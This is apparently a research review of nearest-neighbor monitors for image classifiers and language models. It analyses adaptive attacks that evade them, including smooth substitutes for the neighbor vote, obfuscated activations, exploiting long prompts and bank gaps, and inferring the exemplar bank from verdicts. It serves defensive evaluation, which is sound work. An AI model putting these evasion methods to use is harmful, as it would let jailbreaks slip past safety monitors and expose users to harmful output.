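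Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, used yet another smooth substitute. For each class c, they average the similarity between the altered image and the K nearest stored images of that class, then compute

S_c = exp(average similarity / temperature)

The temperature is a constant that controls how sharply S_c responds to similarity. The attack reduces the correct class's share of the total, S_correct / ΣS_c. This accounts for every class at once, whereas the 2019 attack pushed toward a single wrong class chosen at the start.

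They compared the three attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The underlying network was adversarially trained, and five neighbors voted at each chosen block of layers. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attacks.

| Where neighbors vote | Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack | AdvKNN | ASK |
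|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| Fourth block | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Both blocks | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |

A builder who tested the third-block version in 2020 with the best published attacks could have reported about 59% accuracy in good faith. A better attack later lowered the same defense's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

Keeping the choice of layers secret gave little protection. When the attacker targeted only the third or fourth block and the neighbors voted at the other, accuracy was 49% or 55%. But an attacker who targeted both blocks reduced accuracy to 39% when the neighbors voted at the third block and 37% when they voted at the fourth, almost as low as with full knowledge.

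The ASK experiments also suggest that images are harder to attack when more of their nearest neighbors belong to the correct class, though even a large majority is no guarantee. All 50 nearest neighbors were initially in the correct class for 87% of the images that withstood the attack, compared with only 23% of those that did not.

### Retrained networks and attacked images in the bank

Three of the ASK researchers had already tried to repair DkNN. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, introduced DAEkNN, which makes two changes. It replaces the ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, and it adds a second bank containing attacked copies of the training images with their correct labels. Each bank votes separately, and the bank with closer neighbors gets more weight. They tested each part on CIFAR-10:

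| Classifier | Accuracy on genuine images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 91.8% | 0.1% |
| DkNN with attacked images added | 86.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarially trained network alone | 85.6% | 31.6% |
| DkNN on the adversarially trained network | 79.9% | 46.7% |
| DAEkNN (both changes) | 78.4% | 50.5% |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training. When the network was already adversarially trained, including attacked images in the bank raised accuracy under attack by about four points and lowered accuracy on genuine images by 1.5 points. On MNIST, DAEkNN reached 68.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 62.3% for the adversarially trained network alone.

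The designers ran this test with an attack that took ten gradient steps against the network's own output and ignored the neighbors. The apparent 15-point benefit of adding neighbors to the adversarially trained network may therefore be overstated. The ASK paper allows a rough check because it describes what seems to be the same CIFAR-10 network, with neighbors at the same two blocks. Under the ASK attack, which takes the neighbors into account, accuracy was 39% with Euclidean distance, the measure that DAEkNN uses. If the setups match, about half of the 15-point benefit disappears. The check doesn't cover the version with attacked images in the bank.

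ASK-Defense, from the 2022 paper, trains the network against neighbor-aware attacks. During training, it alters images so that they have as few neighbors of their own class as possible, then adjusts the network to bring them back toward that class. Under the ASK attack on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 35.1% to 42.7% at the third block and from 41.0% to 45.9% with both blocks voting. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, accuracy with both blocks rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

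The designers again tested their own defense, this time with an attack that took the neighbors into account. That attack was closely related to the one the network had trained against, so a different attack might do better. ASK-Defense also raised the accuracy of the network's ordinary output under attack from 31.7% to 40.4%, which suggests that the better features help with or without a neighbor vote. The same defended classifier scored 72% against the 2019 attack, 26 points more than against ASK, so its robustness figure means little unless the attack is specified.

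### Other defenses with the same problem

Other detectors had failed before DkNN. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and evaded all of them. Six did much worse than their designers had reported even against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector. One of the methods monitored a network's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of genuine images. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks with full knowledge of the detectors, five of the ten added no robustness.

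Another of the ten measured how densely training images of the predicted class surrounded a new image in the last hidden layer. Carlini and Wagner considered it effectively a nearest-neighbor classifier on a network's features. It was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of attacked images lay in denser regions than the originals. It did better on MNIST, where evading it raised the mean Euclidean size of the changes from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing them. But the attacker needed only 100 training images to guide the attack. An attacker with separate data from the same source, about 5% of the total, did just as well.

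Some detectors worked on MNIST because the border pixels of genuine digits are almost always exactly zero, while ordinary attacks make them slightly positive. One of the ten detectors relied on this difference, which has nothing to do with adversarial examples in general, and failed on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the seven was a detector based on the distances from an input to its neighbors. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack and took its failure as evidence that the detector was hard to evade. Athalye's team evaded it with an ordinary, non-adaptive attack that pushed images well past the network's decision boundary, and accuracy fell to 5%. DkNN's results had the same weakness, since DkNN did best against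 attacks that barely crossed the boundary.

By 2020, nearly every new defense came with an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defenses from major conferences and circumvented all of them with well-known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. For example, imitating the inner features of an image from another class defeated many detectors, but DkNN had looked robust on MNIST when tested with the first-layer version of this attack. Tramèr's team also found that many defenses, when combined with adversarial training, were weaker than adversarial training alone, as in Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments.

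*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, protects mainly against the type of attack used in training, and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The paper finds no satisfactory defense yet for deployed multimodal systems, which accept images as well as text.

### From pixels to prompts

The methods for attacking the vote also apply to language models, because current monitors look for neighbors among a network's activations too. An attacker who has the bank can replace the vote with a smooth formula or train a small network to imitate it. kNNGuard's inverse-distance weights already make its activation score partly smooth. Averaging over layers, as SALLIE does, shouldn't stop an attacker who includes all those layers in the objective.

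The results on image classifiers apply most directly to monitors that accept images. SALLIE and KCD both work on vision-language models, where an attacker can adjust the pixels of an uploaded image as finely as those of an MNIST digit. Their high detection rates on static image attacks are therefore little reason to expect them to withstand adaptive ones.

Searching for an attack is harder in text than in images because every edit to a prompt makes the activation jump. A smooth substitute that works for changing an image in hundreds of small steps may therefore work poorly for choosing the next word. This doesn't rule out an attack. Athalye's team broke a defense that converted each pixel into a row of zeros and ones. Its designers wanted to make the network behave less linearly, but the conversion also blocked gradients. They measured 50% accuracy under attack without adversarial training,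 and Athalye's team reduced this to zero by using a smooth approximation of the conversion. Pixels are an easier case than tokens because similar brightness levels have similar codes, while words have no such order. But attackers can also search without gradients, and Tramèr's team found that this worked better against some defenses.

An image attack also has an easier goal. It needs only a wrong label, and DkNN takes the label from the neighbors, so moving the activations far enough is sufficient. A prompt attack has to move the activations and still make the model produce harmful output. The closest equivalent to that second requirement in the image experiments is the limit on pixel changes, which is meant to preserve the picture's meaning. Papernot and McDaniel thought this limit was a poor substitute for human judgment, since some altered digits within it were ambiguous. They contrasted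 images with malware, where a tester can run the altered program and see whether it still works. Prompts are more like malware, because a tester can submit the altered prompt and examine the answer.

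## Can a working harmful prompt be made to resemble safe exemplars inside a language model?

Successful jailbreaks tend to produce activations away from those of other harmful requests, even when nobody designed them to evade a monitor. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token's activation at each layer of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, across 32,507 prompts. These included harmless prompts, harmful prompts that failed to get a harmful answer, and successful jailbreaks made with seven published methods. The failed harmful prompts formed a cluster that contained fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' shift away from the cluster was largest in the early and middle layers.

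A jailbreak can move away from unsafe exemplars without moving close to safe ones. On the Gao team's maps, the jailbreaks came closest to harmless prompts in the middle layers, but they mostly occupied separate regions. In the deepest layers, some overlapped with the harmful prompts again. The maps reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are only a rough guide to which exemplars would be nearest.

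Smaller studies had suggested that jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts more closely. The early-exit study used 60 prompts of each type and found that jailbreaks moved toward the center of the harmless prompts. When Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 500 of each, the jailbreaks separated from both the harmless and the harmful prompts. They also revisited a study that used 100 prompts of each type, where a flat boundary put most jailbreaks on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, about half of the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful ones.

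A plain neighbor vote labels every prompt safe or unsafe, even one that resembles neither class. Suppose the closest safe exemplars are at a cosine distance of 0.70 and the closest unsafe ones are at 0.72. The prompt isn't much like any of them, but the monitor passes it. When a prompt is almost equally far from both classes, a small shift in activation space can change the verdict, so an attacker may not need a close match to any safe exemplar.

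In another experiment, Gao's team shifted the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. Without a shift, the model's defenses held more than 99% of the time. They weakened as the shift grew, dropping sharply over a fairly narrow range of distances. Refusal therefore seems to depend on the activation staying within a limited region, and a prompt that leaves this region to avoid a refusal also moves away from the monitor's unsafe exemplars. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model then gives useful harmful answers, since a large random shift can also make a model write nonsense.

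### Static attacks that already pass

Some attacks evade a monitor without being designed to. When Azov and colleagues ran SALLIE on Gemma-3, it missed all 140 image attacks from one collection but caught 99% of those from another. On Phi-3.5, it caught every attack from both. A version of SALLIE that averaged the activations at all positions caught 76% of the attacks missed on Gemma-3, so the model's activations did contain signs of them. The last token's activation didn't reveal them at the layers and threshold the team had chosen. The team measured only detection, so these figures don't show how many of the missed attacks would have worked.

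*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* provides evidence on both conditions. Its detector looks for neighbors among first-token probabilities rather than activations, and its bank holds only harmful requests. The paper tests the detector on six models with 50 fluent jailbreak prompts generated by a published method. It reports that 42 of the 50 prompts drew harmful answers from Gemma-7B without the detector, and 41 did with it. On four of the other five models, the count with the detector was two or fewer.

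The count of 41 may include prompts that passed the detector but drew no harmful answer. For some attacks on three of the models, the designers' counts are higher with the detector than without it, and blocking prompts can't increase the number of harmful answers. But if 42 of the 50 prompts worked and 41 passed the detector, at least 33 did both, a joint evasion rate of at least 66% for an attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. On the same model, the detector stopped all 50 prompts from a different jailbreak method, 27 of which had worked without the detector.

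A prompt passes this detector as long as it is far enough from known harmful requests. A monitor that also stores safe exemplars would apply a different test and might have caught some of these prompts. Still, the result shows that a detector can completely stop one kind of attack and be almost useless against another, even before attackers adapt to it.

### Attacks aimed at monitors of activations

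In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attackers can evade several kinds of monitor by making activations resemble benign ones while the harmful behavior persists.

None of those monitors took a vote among stored exemplars, but one kind is similar enough to be informative. It models the spread of harmless activations and flags anything too far from them. To evade it, an attack has to produce activations near the harmless ones, not just away from the harmful ones. Evasion of this kind of monitor is the best evidence that a working harmful prompt can resemble harmless ones inside a model, although a prompt can be close to the harmless class as a whole without having safe exemplars as its nearest neighbors.

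Static jailbreaks usually failed against the same team's trained monitors, the better of which typically caught at least 90% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. This fits the finding that static jailbreaks mostly form regions of their own, since a classifier can learn to separate those regions from harmless prompts. But the detection rate on static jailbreaks gave little indication of how well the monitors would do against an attack designed to evade them.

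Bailey and colleagues suggest that a model can produce the same behavior from a broad range of activations, which would explain why making a harmful prompt resemble safe exemplars interferes with its effectiveness less than one might expect. But when the model had to write database queries, evading the monitor made its code wrong more often. They also couldn't preserve the model's behavior while making its activations almost perpendicular to natural ones. Evasion may therefore reduce performance more on harmful tasks that require precise work than on those that only require the model to comply.

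### The white-box test of MTK

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed adaptive test of a nearest-neighbor monitor in activation space. They tested MTK, which scores the ranks of a prompt's nearest safe exemplars at every layer, against an attacker who knows the model, its gradients and the monitor. They used two open models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and a later version of Vicuna-7B, and ran comparable attacks on four other detectors, adapting the same published jailbreak method to each detector. They set every threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts.

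The four other detectors all read signals from inside the model:

- HiddenDetect measures how closely the last token's activation aligns with a direction associated with refusals.
- SaP learns a safe region with many flat sides at one layer.
- HSF is a small trained classifier that reads the last layer.
- GradSafe examines the model's gradients instead of its activations.

The table also includes detection rates for the unadapted jailbreak method on Llama-2, which Zhang's team measured separately.

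| Detector | Static attack caught, Llama-2 | Adaptive attack caught, Llama-2 | Adaptive attack caught, Vicuna | Joint evasion rate, Llama-2 | Joint evasion rate, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

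The joint evasion rate across the four other detectors averaged 0.60 on Llama-2 and 0.88 on Vicuna. On Vicuna, none of the four caught any adaptive attacks, and a looser threshold didn't help. SaP missed every attack even though it flagged 8% of harmless prompts, more than the intended 5%.

MTK did far better, but on Llama-2 it still missed 24% of the adaptive attacks, compared with 5% of the static ones. Zhang's team writes that none of its adaptive attacks succeeded in practice. But by its own figures, about one in six attack prompts on Llama-2 and one in eight on Vicuna worked and went unflagged, which is enough for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

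### Reading the sweep

Zhang's team tried three versions of the attack on MTK, labeled A, B and C here. They ran each at nine settings, which differed in how much the attack emphasized evading the monitor over getting a harmful answer. They published all 27 results for Llama-2, and the most informative are below.

| Attack and emphasis on evasion | Prompts that worked | Prompts caught | Joint evasion rate |
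|---|---|---|---|
| C, lowest (the headline result) | 72% | 76% | 0.17 |
| B, lowest | 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| C, moderate | 62% | 71% | 0.18 |
| A, high | 38% | 52% | 0.18 |
| A, highest | 21% | 29% | 0.15 |
| B, the seven highest settings | 0% to 5% | 100% | 0.00 |

The headline result had a lower joint evasion rate, the measure an attacker cares about, than three other settings. Zhang's team judged version C the strongest from its design and reported the setting at which the most prompts worked. Even by that criterion, the headline should have been version B's lowest setting, where 75% of prompts worked. The difference between joint evasion rates of 0.17 and 0.19 is too small to matter, but picking a setting by how many prompts work could hide a much larger gap in another test.

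Reporting one setting at a time probably matters more. An attacker with a copy of the model and monitor can try all 27 settings on the same request and submit only a prompt that works and passes. If success at each setting were independent of the others, this would succeed for about 90% of requests. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are likely to be hard at every setting. But if the published rates are right, it can't be below 19%, the rate at the best single setting. The per-setting results don't show where in this range it lies.

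The team also reports an average detection rate of 0.85 and an average joint evasion rate of 0.07 across the sweep. These averages include the seven settings of version B at which almost no prompts worked and MTK caught everything. Attackers would not use those settings, so including them makes MTK look stronger than it is.

### Do evading and functioning conflict?

Version A gives the clearest sign that evading the monitor conflicts with keeping a prompt effective. As the attack put more emphasis on evasion, MTK's detection rate eventually fell to 29%, but only 21% of the prompts still worked. With less emphasis, most of the prompts worked, but MTK caught most of them. These results are consistent with the idea that disguising a request also removes some of what the model needs to answer it harmfully.

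However, the conflict didn't clearly lower the joint evasion rate. The two settings where MTK caught the fewest prompts have published rates of 0.18 and 0.15, among the higher ones in the sweep. Fewer prompts worked, but a larger share of all prompts went unflagged, which roughly offset the drop.

These joint rates are estimates. Zhang's team multiplied the share of prompts that worked by the share that went unflagged, whereas *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a white-box study of another activation monitor, counts the prompts that both worked and went unflagged. Multiplying would be correct if the detection rate covered only the prompts that worked. But the team reports a detection rate of 100% at settings where no prompt worked, so the rate must cover all attack prompts. Multiplying therefore assumes that a prompt's chance of working is unrelated to its chance of going unflagged, but the test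 was needed to determine whether the two are related.

The separate rates still limit what the true joint rate can be:

| Result | Worked | Unflagged | Published joint rate | Possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, headline | 72% | 24% | 0.17 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Vicuna, headline | 88% | 15% | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Llama-2, A, high emphasis | 38% | 48% | 0.18 | 0 to 0.38 |
| Llama-2, A, highest emphasis | 21% | 71% | 0.15 | 0 to 0.21 |

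If most of the prompts that passed MTK had stopped working, MTK is better than its published figures suggest. If the prompts that passed also tended to work, it could be up to twice as easy to evade at one of these settings. The Vicuna result is the most certain, because so few prompts went unflagged that the share that both passed and worked can't exceed 0.15.

With more emphasis on evasion, version B became worse at both evading the monitor and getting harmful answers. If the two goals really conflicted, an attack would trade one for the other, as version A did. An attack that fails at both is more likely to have a faulty search, so its failure is weak evidence about the monitor. The tests of image classifiers had the same problem when gradients gave the attacker no useful direction.

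MTK's ranks have no usable gradient either, so all three versions used smooth approximations of its score. The main text doesn't report how closely these approximations matched the real score. If they matched it poorly, MTK's advantage over the other four detectors comes partly from being harder to attack with standard tools. A better approximation could remove that part of the advantage, as happened with DkNN on images.

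### How many prompts?

Zhang and colleagues report testing 500 attack prompts and 500 harmless ones, but the published rates suggest that the sweep used far fewer. Of the 19 detection rates below 100%, 16 match a whole number of prompts out of 21, rounded to two decimals (0.76 is 16/21, 0.95 is 20/21 and 0.29 is 6/21). Only about four of the 19 would match by chance. This is an inference from the rounding, but the pattern is hard to explain if each rate came from 500 prompts.

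A detection rate of 76% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 80% with 500 prompts, but about 53% to 92% with 21. With 21 prompts, the headline joint rate of 0.17 would amount to only three or four prompts, and the differences between most settings in the sweep would not be meaningful. For instance, Version C's detection rate moves between 71% and 95% with no clear pattern as the emphasis on evasion rises, as expected from chance with so few prompts.

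MTK still leads the other detectors on Llama-2 despite this problem, because even 53% is well above the 28% that HSF caught, and the remaining three caught 12% or less. But the small sample weakens any precise claim about how often MTK fails, including a claim that the rate stays below 0.2.

### Whose attack, and on which models?

Zhang and colleagues designed both MTK and the attacks on it. The history of image defenses gives little reason to trust a designer's own attack as a measure of the worst case, even though the team had good reason to look for weaknesses and published settings that make their main result look slightly worse. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a harmful prompt's activations among those of harmless prompts throughout the network. Nobody outside the team appears to have published such an attempt on MTK.

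The two models are old and closely related, since this version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2. The sweep covers only Llama 2, and the Vicuna result comes from a single setting. Newer models could make evasion harder or easier. Better safety training may separate harmful requests from safe ones more cleanly. The first-token detector's average accuracy rose from 68% on a version of Gemma-7B without safety training to 94% on the version with it, and to 96% on the newer Gemma-3, but these tests used ordinary prompts rather than adaptive attacks. More capable models are also better at understanding requests in unusual wording, so a disguise may weaken an attack less.

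A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a service with mostly harmless traffic. MTK caught noticeably fewer static attacks at a 1% rate, and the team didn't repeat the adaptive test at that rate. A threshold that allows fewer false alarms would still miss every attack prompt missed at 5%, so the joint evasion rate for the same prompts would be at least as high, and probably higher.

### The missing test of a plain neighbor vote

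None of the four detectors that MTK beat is a nearest-neighbor monitor, so the comparison can't show whether using neighbors made MTK more robust. MTK also uses every layer, while SaP uses one, HSF uses the last and HiddenDetect uses 14. It stores harmful requests as well as harmless ones, uses ranks instead of distances, and looks for unusual sequences instead of averaging. Any of these differences could explain its greater robustness, and a plain nearest-neighbor vote lacks several of these features.

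SALLIE and KCD are the natural candidates for a direct test, but neither paper's main text reports an attack designed against its detector. Azov and colleagues propose further work on changes in how images look, unfamiliar sources of attacks and multi-turn conversations, but not on adaptive attackers.

Neither the kNNGuard abstract by Abdelfattah and colleagues nor Mindgard's account mentions an attacker who knows the bank. Mindgard stresses that attackers constantly change their methods, and argues that a bank operators can update in seconds is a good response. That argument covers how fast operators can react once they notice a new attack, but not how many attacks get through before then or whether attackers can adapt to the new bank just as quickly. Ronchetti's later audit independently tests kNNGuard's vote, but it varies prompt length rather than the attacker's knowledge.

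The evaluation of the first-token detector included an adaptive test. The detector compares probabilities and stores only harmful requests, so even a good result would not establish that a nearest-neighbor vote among activations is robust.

Zhang's team extended MTK to two vision-language models, where its AUROC averaged 0.94 and 0.92 across three collections of static attacks, but tested adaptive attacks only on text. Because attackers can adjust images more precisely than text, MTK's text results may overstate how well it would hold up when users can upload pictures.

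No direct test of a plain nearest-neighbor vote is available, and the indirect evidence is mostly unfavorable. Similar votes failed on images, and most other activation monitors failed on text once someone designed an attack for them. MTK had the most encouraging result, but it uses a more complicated score, and its result may be partly due to weak attacks. kNNGuard's separate text score could make evasion harder, but it can also override the activations. Operators have no good basis for assuming that SALLIE, KCD or kNNGuard would match MTK's joint evasion rate of 0.13 to 0.17 against an attacker who knows the monitor.

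## What do the contents and secrecy of the exemplar bank change?

A nearest-neighbor monitor performs poorly on kinds of prompts that its exemplar bank doesn't represent. Some of these gaps are so large that people get past the monitor without designing an attack.

### Long prompts

Ronchetti gives three reasons why kNNGuard gets worse as prompts get longer. One is that the last token's activation shifts because attention draws on more tokens in longer prompts. The original bank held only prompts of up to 256 tokens, and the monitor standardizes every new activation with the mean and spread of those short prompts' activations. In checking answers against source passages, the average distance to the 13 nearest exemplars rose from about 0.7 to about 0.86 as inputs got longer. At that distance, the nearest exemplars are hardly more relevant than the rest.

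Another reason, which affects only the text score, is that the small model producing it cuts off everything after the first 256 tokens. This made little difference on harmful content, where the harmful subject usually ran through the whole document. When the task was to check an answer, the question and answer came after the passage, so the cut removed them from every long input. But the text score was close to chance on that task even on short inputs.

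The remaining reason is dilution, since one harmful passage in a long document barely changes the final vector.

Ronchetti tried several training-free repairs. The table shows the AUROC on harmful content in prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, averaged over two models.

| Setup | Activation score | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Original bank of short prompts | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| One bank, half short and half long prompts | 0.67 | 0.88 |
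| Separate banks for short and long prompts | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Separate banks, a longer-context text model and window pooling | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Window pooling addresses dilution by scoring the activation at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores. This greatly improved the activation score, but the full monitor did best with separate banks alone. Most of the full monitor's improvement came from storing longer examples.

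The best bank differed between tasks. For checking answers in inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, the mixed bank raised the activation score's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, while separate banks lowered it to 0.65. Ronchetti attributes the drop to a gap between the separate banks, since one stopped at 256 tokens and the other started above 512. The two banks also came from different collections, which may have contributed.

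The sender decides how long a prompt is, so even people who know nothing about the monitor can exploit this gap. Window pooling also needs a carefully chosen threshold. A longer prompt has more windows, so its two highest scores tend to be higher even if it is harmless. Ronchetti reports only the AUROC, which doesn't show how many false alarms this would cause at a fixed threshold.

### Gaps for particular kinds of attack

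SALLIE missed all 140 injections from one collection on Gemma-3, which is harder to explain by the bank alone. Azov and colleagues used the same stored prompts with Phi-3.5, and there SALLIE missed none. The thresholds may explain the difference. SALLIE needed 178 unsafe votes out of 187 to flag an image on Gemma-3, but only six out of 88 on Phi-3.5. Injections whose neighbors were 90% unsafe would therefore all go undetected on Gemma-3. We can't tell from the error rates whether this happened.

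Storing many examples of one kind of attack doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch new ones. About half of SALLIE's 20,000 unsafe exemplars are text injections from a single collection. The text test used injections from a separate part of that collection, yet SALLIE on Phi-3.5 missed 32% of them.

Adding five to ten examples of multi-turn attacks greatly improved KCD's detection of such attacks. Hua and colleagues tried between 0 and 50 examples, repeating each setup five times, and KCD's performance on the original data held up. But the added examples came from the same collection as the 100 test attacks, and KCD's compression network learns to group prompts by dataset, so some of the gain may come from recognizing that collection's style. Testing on multi-turn attacks from other collections would show how much of the gain carries over.

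### What happens when the exemplars change

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) measured how much the choice of exemplars matters. It tested the released version of MTK and three other detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four open models and against static attacks from twelve published families.

Tehabsim's team first found that MTK's threshold was too low. MTK's bank includes 300 safe exemplars from Dolly, a collection of instructions for training chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues also used 200 harmless Dolly prompts to set the threshold in their adaptive tests. Dolly prompts get lower scores than ordinary traffic, probably because the bank contains so many similar prompts, so a threshold based on them is too low for ordinary traffic. When Tehabsim's team set a threshold this way to allow 5% false alarms, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real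 chatbot users.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the false alarm rate to about 5% but reduced detection. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate for the jailbreak method that Zhang's team had adapted fell from 93% to 43%, in a test of only 42 prompts. MTK's results against adaptive attacks on Llama-2 and Vicuna depend on the same kind of Dolly threshold. With either model, such a threshold flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts in real traffic. At a 5% false alarm rate on real traffic, MTK would probably catch considerably fewer adaptive attacks, and its joint evasion rate would be higher than the published 0.13 to 0.17.

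With the corrected threshold, MTK also missed nearly all attacks from one family, SAA, on three of the four models, even though its AUROC on SAA was 0.85 to 0.94 there. On Llama-2, raising the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of SAA from 11% to 100%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold.

To isolate the effect of the bank, Tehabsim's team drew new banks from the same datasets while keeping the test prompts and the outlier detector's random choices fixed. On Mistral-7B, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bank. They caution that some differences between banks were no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

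Tehabsim's team also reran the released code with about 50 random seeds, which determine the bank along with other choices. The seed that Zhang's team had used gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. MTK's published figures are therefore near the top of what its design produces, though Tehabsim's team doesn't speculate about why. A builder who tests only one bank can't tell whether a good result comes from the design or from a lucky choice of bank.

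In another experiment, the team replaced 200 of MTK's 800 unsafe exemplars with examples of SAA and reset the threshold. The table shows detection rates averaged over three banks.

| Model | SAA caught, before → after | Other eleven families caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% |

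Replacing the same 200 exemplars with other ordinary harmful requests had little effect on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the SAA examples caused the improvement on those two models. On every model, the bank with SAA examples caught fewer attacks from the other families, and on Mistral-7B it even caught fewer SAA attacks.

These losses may be larger than an operator would see from adding examples alone, because the experiment also removed 200 ordinary ones. They also depend on MTK's use of ranks, since changing the bank changes the rank sequences of harmless prompts too.

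A plain vote would be more predictable, because adding an unsafe exemplar to its bank can only raise a prompt's score or leave it unchanged. The new entry may push a safe neighbor out of the top k but can't bring one in. The monitor would therefore still catch the attacks it already catches, unless extra false alarms force the operator to raise the threshold.

Errors in the bank can also matter. Three of the unsafe exemplars in MTK's Llama-2 bank were stray bits of formatting. They often ranked close to SAA prompts, and randomly drawn banks with more of them had a higher AUROC on SAA (a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws). When Tehabsim's team replaced them with ordinary harmful requests, the AUROC fell. Part of MTK's apparent ability to rank this family therefore came from these fragments, which someone reading through the unsafe exemplars could have found.

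### Unpublished is not the same as secret

An attacker who has the bank can search for its gaps, so operators have a reason to keep it private. But much of the bank is already public for the published monitors, so operators who deploy them with their default banks can't keep the contents secret. Zhang's team notes that suitable exemplars are readily available from public datasets. Tehabsim's team ran the released code and reproduced MTK's scores prompt by prompt, which requires the same 1,600 exemplars. Azov's team lists every dataset in SALLIE's bank and the number of prompts from each.

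An operator could draw a fresh sample from the same datasets and keep it secret, but an attacker doesn't need the exact bank, only one that gives similar verdicts. The attacker therefore doesn't have to search through the roughly 10^135 ways to choose 50 prompts from a collection of 10,000. In Carlini and Wagner's attack on an image detector, separate data from the same source was enough.

In the experiments with MTK, the average AUROC changed relatively little from one draw of the bank to the next, so an attacker's substitute bank should reproduce the monitor's general behavior. The two banks could still lead to completely different verdicts on a particular family. Keeping the draw private therefore creates some uncertainty for the attacker, but the operator can't easily say how much.

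A claim that a monitor is secure should hold even if the attacker has the exemplar bank. Cryptographers have similarly assumed since the 19th century that the opponent knows the whole design except for a key, which the user picks at random and can replace if it leaks. An exemplar bank makes a poor key because builders choose exemplars that are typical, so a new bank from the same datasets will resemble the one that leaked. Staff, contractors and software suppliers may also have seen the bank, and the operator may never learn that someone has copied it.

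Operators don't have to publish their banks. Secrecy may slow an attacker down, and a bank that includes users' prompts should stay private anyway. But the detection rate that an operator relies on should come from a test in which the attacker had the bank. Operators shouldn't count on secrecy for further protection unless they build in a real random key.

### What the monitor's answers reveal

Outsiders can also learn about the bank from the monitor's verdicts. A verdict carries at most one bit of information and usually much less. If the monitor flags 1% of the prompts that someone sends, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly all verdicts are predictable. Verdicts on prompts near the boundary, where either outcome is likely, carry closer to a full bit.

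A numerical score reveals more than a verdict. A plain vote among 13 neighbors has 14 possible scores, which carry at most 3.8 bits. SALLIE's 80 votes for text on Phi-3.5 allow 81 scores, or at most 6.3 bits. kNNGuard's activation score depends on the exact distances, so reporting it to four decimal places could reveal up to 13 bits. That score would also show whether a small change in wording had brought a prompt closer to passing, whereas a verdict changes only when the prompt crosses the boundary.

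Displaying the neighbors reveals the bank's contents. If each answer shows 13 neighbors from a bank of 100, it exposes 13% of the exemplars, and eight answers could in principle expose all of them. If each answer shows five neighbors from a bank of 65,000, about the size of SALLIE's, exposing the whole bank would take at least 13,000 answers. The neighbors need to be visible to staff who review alarms, but not to customers.

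Even without seeing the neighbors, someone may be able to tell whether a particular prompt is in the bank, which is called membership inference. This is a known risk for trained models, whose weights blend the influence of many examples. A nearest-neighbor monitor stores each example separately, as does a document retrieval system, so a single entry can strongly affect the results for nearby queries.

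The strength of the effect depends on the scoring rule. Suppose someone submits a prompt that is already in the bank, so its distance from its own exemplar is practically zero. In kNNGuard's weighted vote, that exemplar outweighs all the others, and the activation score goes almost to 0 or 1. In an unweighted vote among 13 neighbors, it counts for only one vote. KCD uses the distance to the 50th neighbor, so adding the exemplar only replaces that distance with the distance to what would otherwise be the 49th, which would be very hard to notice.

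Small banks reveal more per answer because each exemplar affects more prompts. In a bank of 100 with k = 13, the average exemplar votes on 13% of all prompts, so even answers to random prompts contain information about it. In a bank of 65,000 with k = 5, the average exemplar votes on fewer than one prompt in 10,000. A prompt very close to an exemplar could still reveal it, so a large bank mainly protects entries that the outsider can't guess.

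These figures follow from the scoring rules, not from measurements of a deployed monitor. Query limits would slow such probing. The leakage is also a privacy problem if the bank contains users' prompts, because a stranger might be able to confirm that someone had sent a particular message.

### Planted exemplars

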